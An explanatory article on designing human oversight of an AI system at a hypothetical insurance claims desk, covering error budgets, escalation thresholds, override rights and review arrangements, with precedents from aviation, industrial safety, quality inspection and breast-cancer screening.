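# Dividing work between people and AI with escalation thresholds, override rights and error budgets

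## What has to be designed, and an example to follow

Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies handle many similar cases, such as claims, payments and changes to records. An AI system can take many of these cases from start to finish, reading the file, choosing a result and carrying it out. Some results will be wrong, and staff have to spend time checking to find out which. If a person redid every case, the organisation would gain little from the AI, so it has to decide in advance which results may take effect unchecked, which cases must go to a person first, how many mistakes it will accept, and who may stop the system or undo what it has done. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the broader question of how to divide work between them function allocation, and it is much older than current AI.

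### An invented claims desk

In this hypothetical example, an insurer's claims desk handles 10,000 cases a month with the help of an AI system. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The work falls into three classes. Class A is routine record changes (such as a new address), class B is payments, and class C is refusals of medical cover.

| | Class A: record changes | Class B: payments | Class C: refusals of cover |
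|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per month | 8,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Cost of one error | $20 | $400 | $20,000 |
| One review | 10 minutes, $8 | 10 minutes, $8 | 30 minutes, $24 |
| Error rate of the AI alone | 1.5% | 4% | unknown |
| AI errors per month | 120 | 72 | unknown |
| Monthly loss with no review | $2,400 | $28,800 | unknown |
| Monthly cost of reviewing every case | $64,000 | $14,400 | $4,800 |

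Reviewing everything would take about 1,733 hours a month, the full working time of more than ten people. Most of those hours would go to class A, where the desk would spend $64,000 to prevent at most $2,400 of loss. In class B, a full review costs half as much as the errors, so it saves money only if reviewers find more than half of them. Class C is the smallest class and the hardest to reason about, because nobody knows how often the AI is wrong there. An error rate of 1% would mean two wrong refusals and $40,000 of loss a month, and preventing a single error would pay for four months of reviews.

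### The terms, and how they pull on one another

A, B and C are criticality classes, which are groups of tasks whose errors do similar harm and are equally hard to undo. Within a class, each case is either released or escalated. Release means letting the AI's result take effect without a person reviewing it. Escalation means passing the case, before the result takes effect, to a reviewer, a person who checks the AI's result or decides the case afresh. The automation rate is the share of cases the desk releases.

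To decide whether to release or escalate a result, the desk needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The escalation threshold is the estimated chance of error above which a case goes to a reviewer. This rule is only as reliable as the estimate, so the AI's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that 90% of the results it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

An escaped error is a wrong result that takes effect because neither the AI nor a reviewer caught it. The error budget of a class is the number or share of escaped errors the class may produce in a set period. Setting a budget above zero means openly accepting that some errors will get through, and it gives the desk a fixed point at which to act.

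An override right is a person's recognised power to stop, refuse or reverse an AI decision, and the means to use it. A clerk whose job description includes reversing payments, but who has no way to do so on screen, has no override right in this sense.

Verification load is the working time that people spend checking AI results. It includes audits, in which the desk rechecks a random sample of finished cases to estimate how many errors have escaped. Some load remains even when the desk releases everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with little supervision, describes how the effort shifts to before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, people have to set the limits of the system's authority and decide which actions need confirmation. Afterwards, they have to validate the result and repair unintended effects. If a customer disputes the outcome, the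 organisation also needs preserved evidence and a way for the customer to challenge it. At the claims desk, much of that effort would fall outside the review times in the table.

Drift, finally, is a change over time in the accuracy of the AI, of the reviewers, or of the two together.

None of these quantities can move alone. The number of escaped errors in a class follows from a short sum:

escaped errors = errors in released cases + errors in escalated cases × (1 − catch rate)

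The catch rate is the share of AI errors sent to reviewers that they find and correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the class B threshold sends 450 of the 1,800 payments to reviewers, and that these contain 48 of the 72 errors. With a catch rate of 75%, reviewers correct 36 errors and miss 12. The other 24 errors are in payments released without review, so 36 errors escape in total. The review takes 75 hours.

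The manager decides that 36 escaped errors are too many and lowers the threshold, so that 900 payments go to review, containing 60 of the errors. At the same catch rate, only 27 errors would escape, but the reviews would take 150 hours. If the manager adds no staff, each payment gets five minutes instead of ten. If the catch rate then drops to 50%, reviewers would miss 30 errors and another 12 would escape in the payments released without review, for a total of 42, which is more than before the manager lowered the threshold.

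Drift can increase the number of undetected errors even if nobody changes a setting. At the first threshold, if the AI's error rate in class B rises from 4% to 6%, it makes 108 errors a month. If its confidence does not fall along with its accuracy, reviewers still receive about 450 payments. Their workload looks normal, but many of the 36 additional errors may be among the 1,350 payments that nobody opens. An override right changes the cost of an error. If a clerk can recall a wrong payment on the same day, the average error costs less than $400, so the desk can release more payments without review.

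### Dividing work between people and machines

The earliest well-known attempt at a general rule came from aviation. Ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, drew up a research plan for American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which they compared what people and machines do better. They judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, computing and deducing, and doing many things at once.

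The psychologists also rightly cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that machine learning had since given computers inductive reasoning, and that computers had overtaken people in face recognition under some conditions. An AI that reads a claim, recalls the policy wording and proposes a decision is doing work that was on the human side of the 1951 list.

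Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose objections de Winter and Dodou report, criticised the list on more basic grounds than its age. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In their view, handing a task to a computer changes the work that remains, which creates new human strengths and weaknesses that the designer often did not expect. Fitts himself called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate a function when the machine does it better. But they offer it as an explanation of choices already made, not as a guide for engineers, so their defence is of limited help to a designer. They also grant that the list leaves out safety and economic value, so it gives the claims desk no reason to treat a wrong address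 differently from a wrong refusal of cover.

Later work replaced the choice between person and machine with degrees. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator at the surface shares the work with a computer. They described ten levels of automation, with the computer's share growing as the person's control shrinks. An AI that proposes a payment and waits for a clerk's approval ranks lower on such a scale than one that pays at once. The scale became very influential, and Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Its weakness is that it measures automation and human control on a single dimension, so it cannot represent a system that automates a task completely while staff keep strong powers to halt and reverse it.

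*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. For class A, the desk might automate all four. For class C, it might let the AI collect the medical records and compare them with the policy, but leave the decision to refuse with a person. Deciding stage by stage is more useful than assigning the whole task to either AI or a person, because the desk can save time on a refusal and still have a person make the judgement. The paper also shares a premise with critics of the Fitts list, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

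### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what that change does to the people involved. She wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controls run the process and an operator stands by for abnormal conditions. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. Taking away the easy parts of the job also makes the difficult parts harder.

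Operators lose practice first, and without it their physical skills and their ability to recall how the plant behaves both decay. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had gained when they worked the process manually, a background the next generation would not have.

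Operators also lose touch with the current state of the process. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in suddenly hasn't had that time and must decide on very little information.

Monitoring fails for a different reason. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask a person to judge whether a computer has decided well if the organisation installed it because it decides better than a person. On this argument, the person monitoring can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

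Checking can even make performance worse. Bainbridge mentioned a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Fitts and colleagues outlined much of this in 1951. They called people poor monitors, warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at flying manually, and doubted that people could reliably take over from a complex machine when it broke down. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, following the precedent of railways, which relied on people to move traffic and mainly on automatic devices to prevent collisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

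Only part of the argument applies to an office. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a claim can usually wait until the afternoon, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure. The points about practice and attention fit the claims desk better. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply them to today's AI agents and argue that overseeing such systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, so extending it to claims staff is only a reasonable inference. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with increasingly autonomous agents, adds that a person can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention.

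Releasing most of class A is sensible, but it leaves reviewers at the claims desk with doubtful payments, refusals of cover and very little ordinary work. Staff who did the job before the AI arrived still know what a normal file looks like, because they handled thousands of plain cases. A clerk hired afterwards has to learn to recognise a wrong refusal without that experience, and the $24 price of a class C review includes nothing for training.

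## Grading tasks by harm and setting an error budget for each grade

The claims desk example began with three classes already defined. A real desk has to define its own before it can choose an escalation threshold, because the right threshold depends on how many errors each class is allowed. It grades every action the AI can take by the harm a mistake would do, then gives each grade an error budget. Engineers who certify aircraft, design safety equipment or inspect factory goods have tied tolerated failure rates to harm for decades. The idea of treating tolerated failures as a budget to use up is newer and comes from people who run large online services.

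### Splitting the work into single actions

The desk should grade single actions, meaning steps that each change something, such as saving an address, sending money or posting a letter. "Handling a claim" is too coarse to grade because its steps can do different amounts of harm. To refuse medical cover, for example, the AI reads the records, compares them with the policy, drafts a letter, enters the refusal and sends the letter. A mistake in the draft harms nobody while a clerk can still change it, but once the letter has gone out, a patient may cancel an operation.

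The desk scores each action on five points: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, how long before someone notices, how many people it affects, and whether those people agreed to the risk. The scores for a few of the desk's actions might look like this.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the desk undo it? | When does someone notice? | People affected | Did they agree to the risk? | Grade |
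|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for a clerk | None yet | Yes, by editing | Before it goes out | None outside the desk | Does not arise | No budget needed |
| Change a postal address | Low | Yes, in minutes | When post goes astray | One household | Partly, since they asked for the change | A |
| Pay a claim | Moderate | Often, if quick | Soon if too low, perhaps never if too high | One customer, or the insurer | The insurer did, the customer did not | B |
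| Refuse medical cover | Very high | The money yes, missed treatment no | Perhaps only if the patient objects | One patient and their family | No | C |
| Send medical files outside the insurer | Very high | No | Perhaps never | Up to every customer | No | Forbidden |

The time until someone notices an error gets its own score because harm often grows while the error stays hidden. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats hidden faults in aircraft as a separate problem for the same reason. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains a rule that requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures (faults that nobody has detected) as far as is practical. Manufacturers may use periodic checks to limit how long such a fault can last. At the claims desk, overpayments are the obvious latent error, since a customer who receives too much has little reason to report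 it.

Errors that cost the same can differ in whether whoever bears the loss accepted the risk. An insurer that overpays a claim by $400 chose to use the AI, whereas a customer underpaid by $400 probably never had a choice. If the insurer offered instant automated settlement of small claims, explained how often it goes wrong and made corrections easy, customers who took the offer would have accepted some of that risk. A patient whose claim the AI refuses has not accepted any such risk.

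Grading should start from the harm that remains after any repair. A bad score on another point can then raise the grade, but a good score can't lower it. This is safer than averaging the five scores. A wrong refusal, for example, is severe, partly irreversible and easy to miss, but it usually affects only one patient, and averaging in that low score would pull its grade down.

Actions need to be graded individually because a grade for the whole application doesn't separate its dangerous actions from the harmless ones. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running online services, describes two failures of a contacts application that no single grade could fit. In one, profile pictures sometimes don't load. In the other, the application shows one user's private contacts to someone else. Google's engineers would fix the pictures promptly, but they would consider it right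 to take the whole service down over the leaked contacts.

The same would happen at the insurer's desk if the insurer graded the whole system once and allowed 169 errors a month in 10,000 cases, or about 1.7%. The system would be within that limit whether all 169 errors were wrong addresses, costing $3,380, or wrong refusals, costing $3.38 million.

A class that sounds harmless can also include a dangerous action. "Record changes", for example, includes changes to a customer's bank details. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 changes in class A were new bank details, and each error cost $5,000 because a claim payment went to a stranger. A 2% budget would allow 1.6 of these errors a month, costing $8,000, while 2% of the whole class at $20 an error comes to only $3,200. In the example, a separate team therefore handles bank details, and class A holds only changes that are cheap to correct.

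AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on a computer, can take too many different actions to grade each one by hand, so a scale with worked examples helps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 to 10 for the actions of the company's coding agent. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, like overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

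The examples are the useful part because a grader can compare a new action with deleting production rows, whereas "serious" means different things to different people. The insurer could write its own examples, such as 0 for rewording an unsent draft, 7 for deleting open claims from the live system, and 10 for publishing every customer's medical history. A single number combines how bad the harm is, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it, so the desk should also keep the separate scores. A harm score doesn't determine how often an action is allowed to go wrong.

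### How older fields tie failure rates to harm

Aircraft certification has the most explicit table of harm grades and error budgets. The FAA classifies each possible system failure by its effect and sets the maximum probability it allows for that failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
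| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

A failure also counts as hazardous if it overloads the pilots so badly that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks properly. An insurer could likewise grade an AI fault as more severe if it would also overload the reviewers who are supposed to catch it.

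British regulators used rough division to set the limit of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure when they certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which came to one per billion hours. The FAA still uses the figure, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

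An office can adopt the regulators' method more easily than their numbers. The regulators began with the total harm they would accept and divided it among its causes, rather than starting from the error rate the equipment achieved. They also didn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. The FAA warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience suggests that the failure can happen. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts controls on the development process, which become stricter as the possible harm grows.

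Designers of industrial safety equipment grade each protective function by how much it must reduce a risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022) defines four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function must reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, level 2 by 100 to 1,000, level 3 by 1,000 to 10,000, and level 4 by 10,000 to 100,000. If a machine would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a level 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would make that about once in 800 years. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also states the requirement as a failure rate, allowing a level 3 function to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 of the times it is needed.

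The level applies to a single function, not to the plant or the computer that runs it. In IEC's example, the function is to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it is set at level 2 with a 150-fold reduction in risk. The claims desk also needs a level for each function, because rating the insurer's whole AI system "high risk", whatever its legal class, doesn't establish how reliable the step that sends a refusal has to be.

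Factory inspection is closer to office work because both involve many similar items, a few of them faulty. An inspector samples each batch and accepts or rejects it based on the number of faulty items in the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sorts defects into three kinds. A critical defect would endanger people who use or depend on the product, or would probably prevent a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from performing its function. A major defect is likely to make the item fail or materially reduce its usefulness. A minor defect has little effect on the item's use.

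The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers records and administrative procedures, so it could reasonably be applied to claims. Its final draft (ISO, 2025) labels the classes with letters and assigns the smallest tolerated rate to class A, the most serious, which reverses the claims desk's lettering. The US Food and Drug Administration bases its glove inspections on this standard. The FDA's *Surgeons' Gloves and Patient Examination Gloves; Defects* (2011) sets a limit of 1.5% defective for surgeons' gloves and 2.5% for examination gloves, even though a hole is the same defect in both.

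Inspectors have also had to explain that tolerating a rate of defects does not make the defects acceptable. ISO calls its limit the "worst tolerable quality level" and adds that setting it does not make that level desirable. The Department of Defense states that choosing a limit gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit. An insurer needs the same clause, because a customer whose claim the AI wrongly refuses is owed a correction even if the desk is well within its budget for the month.

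### Where the error budget comes from

Google created error budgets to settle a conflict between two groups of its staff. Developers benefited from releasing software quickly, while reliability engineers benefited from keeping it stable, and every release put that stability at risk. Teams had usually reached an informal balance, but nobody could show that it reflected more than who negotiated better.

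A shared number, the error budget, replaced the bargaining. Product managers set a reliability target for the quarter, and a monitoring system measures the service's actual reliability. The budget is the amount of failure the target allows. A target of 99.9% allows 0.1%, which is about 43 minutes of complete outage in a thirty-day month. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them.

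Developers may ship new versions while some budget remains. A fault that causes 0.0002% of a quarter's requests to fail uses up a fifth of a 0.001% budget. When the budget runs low, developers have their own reason to test more. Network outages also count against the budget, whoever was at fault. The claims desk should likewise count every escaped error, whether nobody reviewed the AI's work or a reviewer let the error through. Google adds that the scheme works only if the reliability team can stop a launch, and the desk also needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for what happens when a budget runs out.

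To set an error budget, Google compares the value of fewer failures with the cost of preventing them. For a service that earns $1 million from requests of equal value, raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that. The same calculation works for Class B. Cutting its error budget from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent 1.8 errors a month, worth $720. That is the cost of 90 reviews, so the cut saves money only if it takes fewer than 90 extra reviews a month.

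Google also argues against one high standard for everything. Some internal users of its storage system Bigtable needed fast answers, while others ran large analyses and could wait. Building the whole system to the stricter standard would have cost far too much, so Google ran separate clusters. The clusters for analyses could cost as little as 10% to 50% of what the others did. Grading office work brings the same kind of saving, since the desk doesn't have to apply class C care to 8,000 record changes.

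### From minutes of downtime to wrong decisions

Counting errors is the most awkward of the things that change when an insurer budgets for wrong decisions. A failed request normally leaves an error in a log, which a monitoring system can count by the second. But a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one in the insurer's records, and the desk discovers the difference only when somebody rechecks the case or the customer complains. Its figure for the budget used is therefore always an estimate and usually late.

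The harm from a wrong decision also lasts longer than the harm from a web page failing to load, which is mostly over when the user tries again a moment later. A wrong refusal stays in force until someone finds it, and by then the patient may have borrowed money or gone without treatment.

Google can also rely on its users not noticing very small failure rates. It measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and users can't distinguish failures below that level from faults in their own connection. Patients, however, notice when they are refused cover. The nearest equivalent to a background rate is the error rate of the clerks who did the work before the AI, which gives the insurer a baseline for comparison but doesn't hide the remaining errors from patients.

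The two traditions disagree over whether an organisation should use up its allowance. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that greatly exceeds it has missed chances to add features or cut costs. ISO wants producers to stay consistently better than the limit. Google's view is reasonable for class A, where a desk that pays $8 to prevent a fraction of a $20 error is wasting its reviewers' time. ISO's view is better for refusals of cover, because a good year so far is no reason to loosen the checks on medical decisions.

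### Budgets for the claims desk

The manager sets budgets of 2%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

| | Class A: record changes | Class B: payments | Class C: refusals of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per month | 8,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Error budget | 2% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Escaped errors allowed per month | 160 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Cost of one error | $20 | $400 | $20,000 |
| Expected monthly loss at the budget | $3,200 | $3,600 | $2,000 |
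| Expected loss per case at the budget | $0.40 | $2 | $10 |
| AI errors per month before any review | 120 | 72 | unknown |

The losses add up to $8,800 a month. A manager using the Concorde method would start with that total, ask the directors whether they accept it, and divide it among the classes.

In Class A, the AI alone makes 120 errors against a budget of 160, so the desk can release every record change and stay 40 errors under budget.

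In Class B, the AI makes 72 errors and only 9 may escape. Even if the desk sent all 1,800 payments to reviewers, they would have to catch 87.5% of the errors to stay within budget. At the 75% catch rate assumed earlier, 18 errors would escape, twice the budget, so lowering the escalation threshold isn't enough on its own. Before adopting the 0.5% budget, the insurer has to improve the AI, help its reviewers catch more errors, or accept that it can't meet that budget.

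As a rough guide to human error, the UK's safety regulator HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may improve this to one in a hundred at best. If claims reviewers missed one error in ten, a full review of class B would let 7.2 errors through and just meet the budget. But HSE's figure is for plant operators, who often have alarms to prompt them. A wrong payment sets off no alarm, so one in ten may well be optimistic for an office. The FAA is more cautious and does not consider it feasible to put numbers on the probability of crew errors.

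At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, class C would produce two errors a month, and review would have to cut that twentyfold to meet the budget of 0.1. A twentyfold reduction falls within the range of IEC's lowest safety level, so the demand is modest by industrial standards. But reviewers who missed one error in ten would let through 0.2 errors a month, double the budget. The desk would then need either much better review or a second safeguard.

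A monthly budget of a tenth of an error is also awkward to manage. It allows one wrong refusal every ten months on average, so a single one puts the desk at ten times its budget for that month. A yearly budget of 1.2 errors makes more sense, though even a year without errors would be weak evidence, because proving so low a rate takes many cases. The Department of Defense limits its sampling plans to tolerated rates of 0.01% or more. Class C's rate is only five times that minimum, and it has far fewer cases than a factory batch may contain. For refusals, the insurer will have to control how people and software reach the decision as well as count the results, as the FAA does with systems too complex to test fully.

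The three monthly losses are similar, but the losses per case are not. The desk accepts an expected loss of 40 cents on a record change and $10 on a refusal. To hold every case to 40 cents, it would have to cut the class B budget to 0.1%, or 1.8 errors a month, and the class C budget to 0.002%, or one wrong refusal in about 21 years. Aviation cuts the tolerated rate a hundredfold for each step up in severity. The desk cuts it fourfold from A to B, although an error costs twenty times as much, and tenfold from B to C, although an error costs fifty times as much. The insurer may have good reasons, since the last few errors are the most expensive to prevent, but the directors should understand that they are choosing how much risk patients bear.

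### Prohibitions, separate budgets and caps

Some people will object to setting error budgets at all, because a budget of 0.1 wrong refusals a month means accepting in advance that a patient will sometimes miss treatment. Part of the answer is that errors occur whether or not anyone sets a budget, and leaving them uncounted doesn't protect patients.

The objection is right about some actions, though, and practice in the older fields supports it. The Concorde standard originally gave no tolerated probability for any single catastrophic failure, because its engineers held that no single fault, however unlikely, should be able to destroy the aircraft. The FAA still requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause one. The flat prohibition on single faults still protects the aircraft if the calculated probability is wrong.

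The insurer should prohibit the AI at the claims desk from sending medical files outside the company. No business need justifies letting the AI do this alone, nobody can reverse it, and one occurrence could affect every customer. The insurer should enforce the ban by withholding the permission from the AI's account, because an instruction alone would leave the AI able to send the files. It should also check for other ways files could get out, since an AI that can't email a file might still be able to attach it to an ordinary letter.

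Refusals are different, because an insurer must sometimes refuse a claim. It can require a person to decide before the AI sends a refusal, which is probably wise for class C. But people will make mistakes too, especially if they work from the AI's summary of the file, so wrong refusals still need an error budget.

A class can also meet its budget on average while one group of customers bears most of the errors. Suppose 180 of the 1,800 monthly payments go to customers whose medical bills are in a foreign language, which the AI reads less well. The desk lets 9 errors through, which just meets its budget of 0.5%. If 6 of the 9 fall on those 180 payments, their error rate is 3.3%, about 18 times the 0.19% rate for the rest.

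The remedy is to hold each group to the class budget separately. Industrial standards offer some precedent. The Department of Defense lets inspectors set a limit for a group of defects and further limits for subgroups within it, and ISO tells users with several producers or production processes to apply its scheme to each one separately. These rules cover kinds of defect and sources of goods, so applying them to groups of customers goes beyond the standards. The extension is natural, though, because an AI reading foreign bills is in effect a different process from the same AI reading domestic ones.

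Separate budgets leave few errors to count in each group. Half a percent of 180 payments is 0.9 errors a month, too few to judge by, so the desk would have to combine most of a year's results before it could conclude much. Only about a tenth of the cases in a random audit of class B would come from this group, so the desk would also need to oversample it. Each added group raises the chance of a false alarm, and with twenty groups, some will exceed their budgets by luck alone. The insurer should choose in advance a few groups where it has reason to expect trouble and which it can identify from its records.

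Errors that occur together are the most serious difficulty for an AI system, and a manager working with a monthly budget may overlook them by picturing nine unrelated errors spread through the month. Google distinguishes a constant low rate of failures from an occasional complete outage, noting that the two can produce the same number of errors but do very different damage to the business. The IEC similarly distinguishes random failures, where a part wears out, from systematic ones, where the specification or the software is wrong. It describes a study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, in which 44% of the failures came from the specification and more than 60% were built in before the system entered service. Systematic failures were the main reason for inventing safety integrity levels.

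Many AI errors are likely to be systematic. Clerks who misunderstand a policy tend to do so in different ways and on different days, but an AI system that misreads a clause may well misread it in every claim that depends on it. Suppose the insurer revises its rates for physiotherapy, and the AI underpays every such claim from then on. If there are 20 of these claims a day and nobody notices for ten working days, 200 customers receive too little. The $80,000 loss uses up 22 months of the class B budget in a fortnight, though an average over several years might still look fine.

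A cap on volume limits the damage from such a batch, whatever its cause. The largest possible loss follows from three numbers:

largest batch loss = cases released per day × days until someone notices × cost of one error

The insurer could rule that, for the first month after any change of rates, the AI may release no more than 5 payments a day under the new rates. Losses from the released payments over the same ten days could then be at most $20,000. Reviewers would check the other 15 payments a day, at a cost of $120. Reviewers who see the same underpayment 15 times in a day will probably notice the pattern long before the tenth day, so the cap may help the insurer find the error sooner as well as reduce the number of people underpaid.

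That benefit depends on the reviewers not making the same mistake as the AI. The FAA tells manufacturers not to assume that failures are independent, and to look for shared causes such as an error in specification or maintenance. If the claims reviewers check physiotherapy payments against the same faulty rate table that the AI uses, they will approve all fifteen.

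## Choosing who decides and who checks

The value of a check depends on the evidence the reviewer works from, who looks at the case first, what the reviewer has already seen, and whether the result can still change. If a clerk and an AI both review an insurer's payments, the number of errors they let through could depend on which of them goes first.

### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens | When a person looks |
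|---|---|---|
| Release with audit | The AI decides, and staff recheck a random sample | Afterwards, and only at the sample |
| Sorting | The AI scores each case, and the score determines how much human checking it gets | Before the result takes effect, if at all |
| Person first | A person decides, then software flags any disagreement with the AI | Before seeing the AI's answer |
| Draft and approve | The AI proposes a result, and a person accepts or changes it | After seeing the AI's answer |
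| Plan approval | The AI lists its intended steps, a person approves the list, and the AI carries it out | Before the work starts |
| Person alone | A person decides without the AI | Throughout |

Release with audit takes the least staff time. Rechecking 2% of the 8,000 record changes in class A would take about 27 hours a month, while checking all of them would take 1,333. But an audit mostly protects future customers, because the sample would contain only two or three of the month's 120 errors and the rest would stand until somebody complained. Auditing suits frequent, minor, reversible actions and fails on rare, serious ones. If two of the 200 refusals in class C were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them in only about one month in five.

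Sorting cases by the AI's doubt score directs people's time to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. People check high-scoring cases fully and low-scoring ones quickly or not at all. This works if the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases it scores as doubtful. It works poorly when the AI is confident but wrong. For example, if the AI misreads a clause and applies that reading to every claim with the same low score, the errors all fall in the cases people check least.

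When the person goes first, the AI's answer can't influence the initial judgement, and the clerk keeps practising the whole job. This requires a full human decision on every case, plus time to settle disagreements. Someone has to settle them, because otherwise an objection from either the person or the AI decides the case. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed a German simulation in which either the AI or a single radiologist could have a woman called back for more tests. Without a meeting to resolve disagreements, up to 25.5% of women would have been called back instead of 13.4%, with no change in the number of cancers found.

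Draft and approve will seem the most natural choice to many offices because it resembles a manager signing off a junior's work. It is fast when drafts are usually right, but the draft directs the reviewer's attention to what it contains. A refusal letter may quote the correct clause but leave out a hospital report that establishes an exception, and a clerk who reads only the letter cannot notice the omission. The clerk also starts from an answer that looks finished, which brings back the problem Bainbridge described, where people judge only whether a result seems acceptable.

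Plan approval suits long tasks with many small steps. To correct the 200 physiotherapy payments from the earlier example, the insurer's AI could propose a list of customers, a formula and a total, and a clerk could check these once instead of approving 200 transfers. But if the plan doesn't account for customers who have already complained and been paid, the AI may follow it exactly and pay them again. So the approval should come with limits, such as a maximum total and an instruction to stop when a file differs from what the plan assumed.

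A person working alone is the right choice when the AI lacks the necessary information or has no track record on that kind of case. It is a poor default for other cases, because experts miss things too. In the Swedish screening trial described below, about a quarter of the cancers among women whose scans were read by two radiologists without AI were diagnosed only after the screening had cleared the women.

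### Sorting scans in Sweden

Like the claims desk, breast screening involves a great many similar cases, nearly all of them normal, and too few experts. Many European programmes have two radiologists independently read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). Missed cancers tend to come to light eventually, so researchers can count the kind of missed error that an office might never discover.

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the software marked suspicious areas only for scores of 8 and above, so most single readers worked without marks. The radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's alarm was obviously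 false.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Reading nine scans once and the tenth twice takes 11 readings, 45% fewer than the 20 needed to read all ten twice. The measured cut in the trial was 44%, so the rule for allocating readers accounts for nearly all of it.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed up the women. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval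 cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if it could not plausibly be more than 20% worse, and it passed narrowly.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase false alarms. The AI group also required little more than half as much reading.

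An insurer can borrow the design of this trial, but its claims desk handles too few cases to repeat it. The difference in interval cancers was roughly 11 women among more than 100,000, and the results appeared three years after the last woman joined. At 200 refusals a month, the claims desk would need more than 40 years to handle as many cases.

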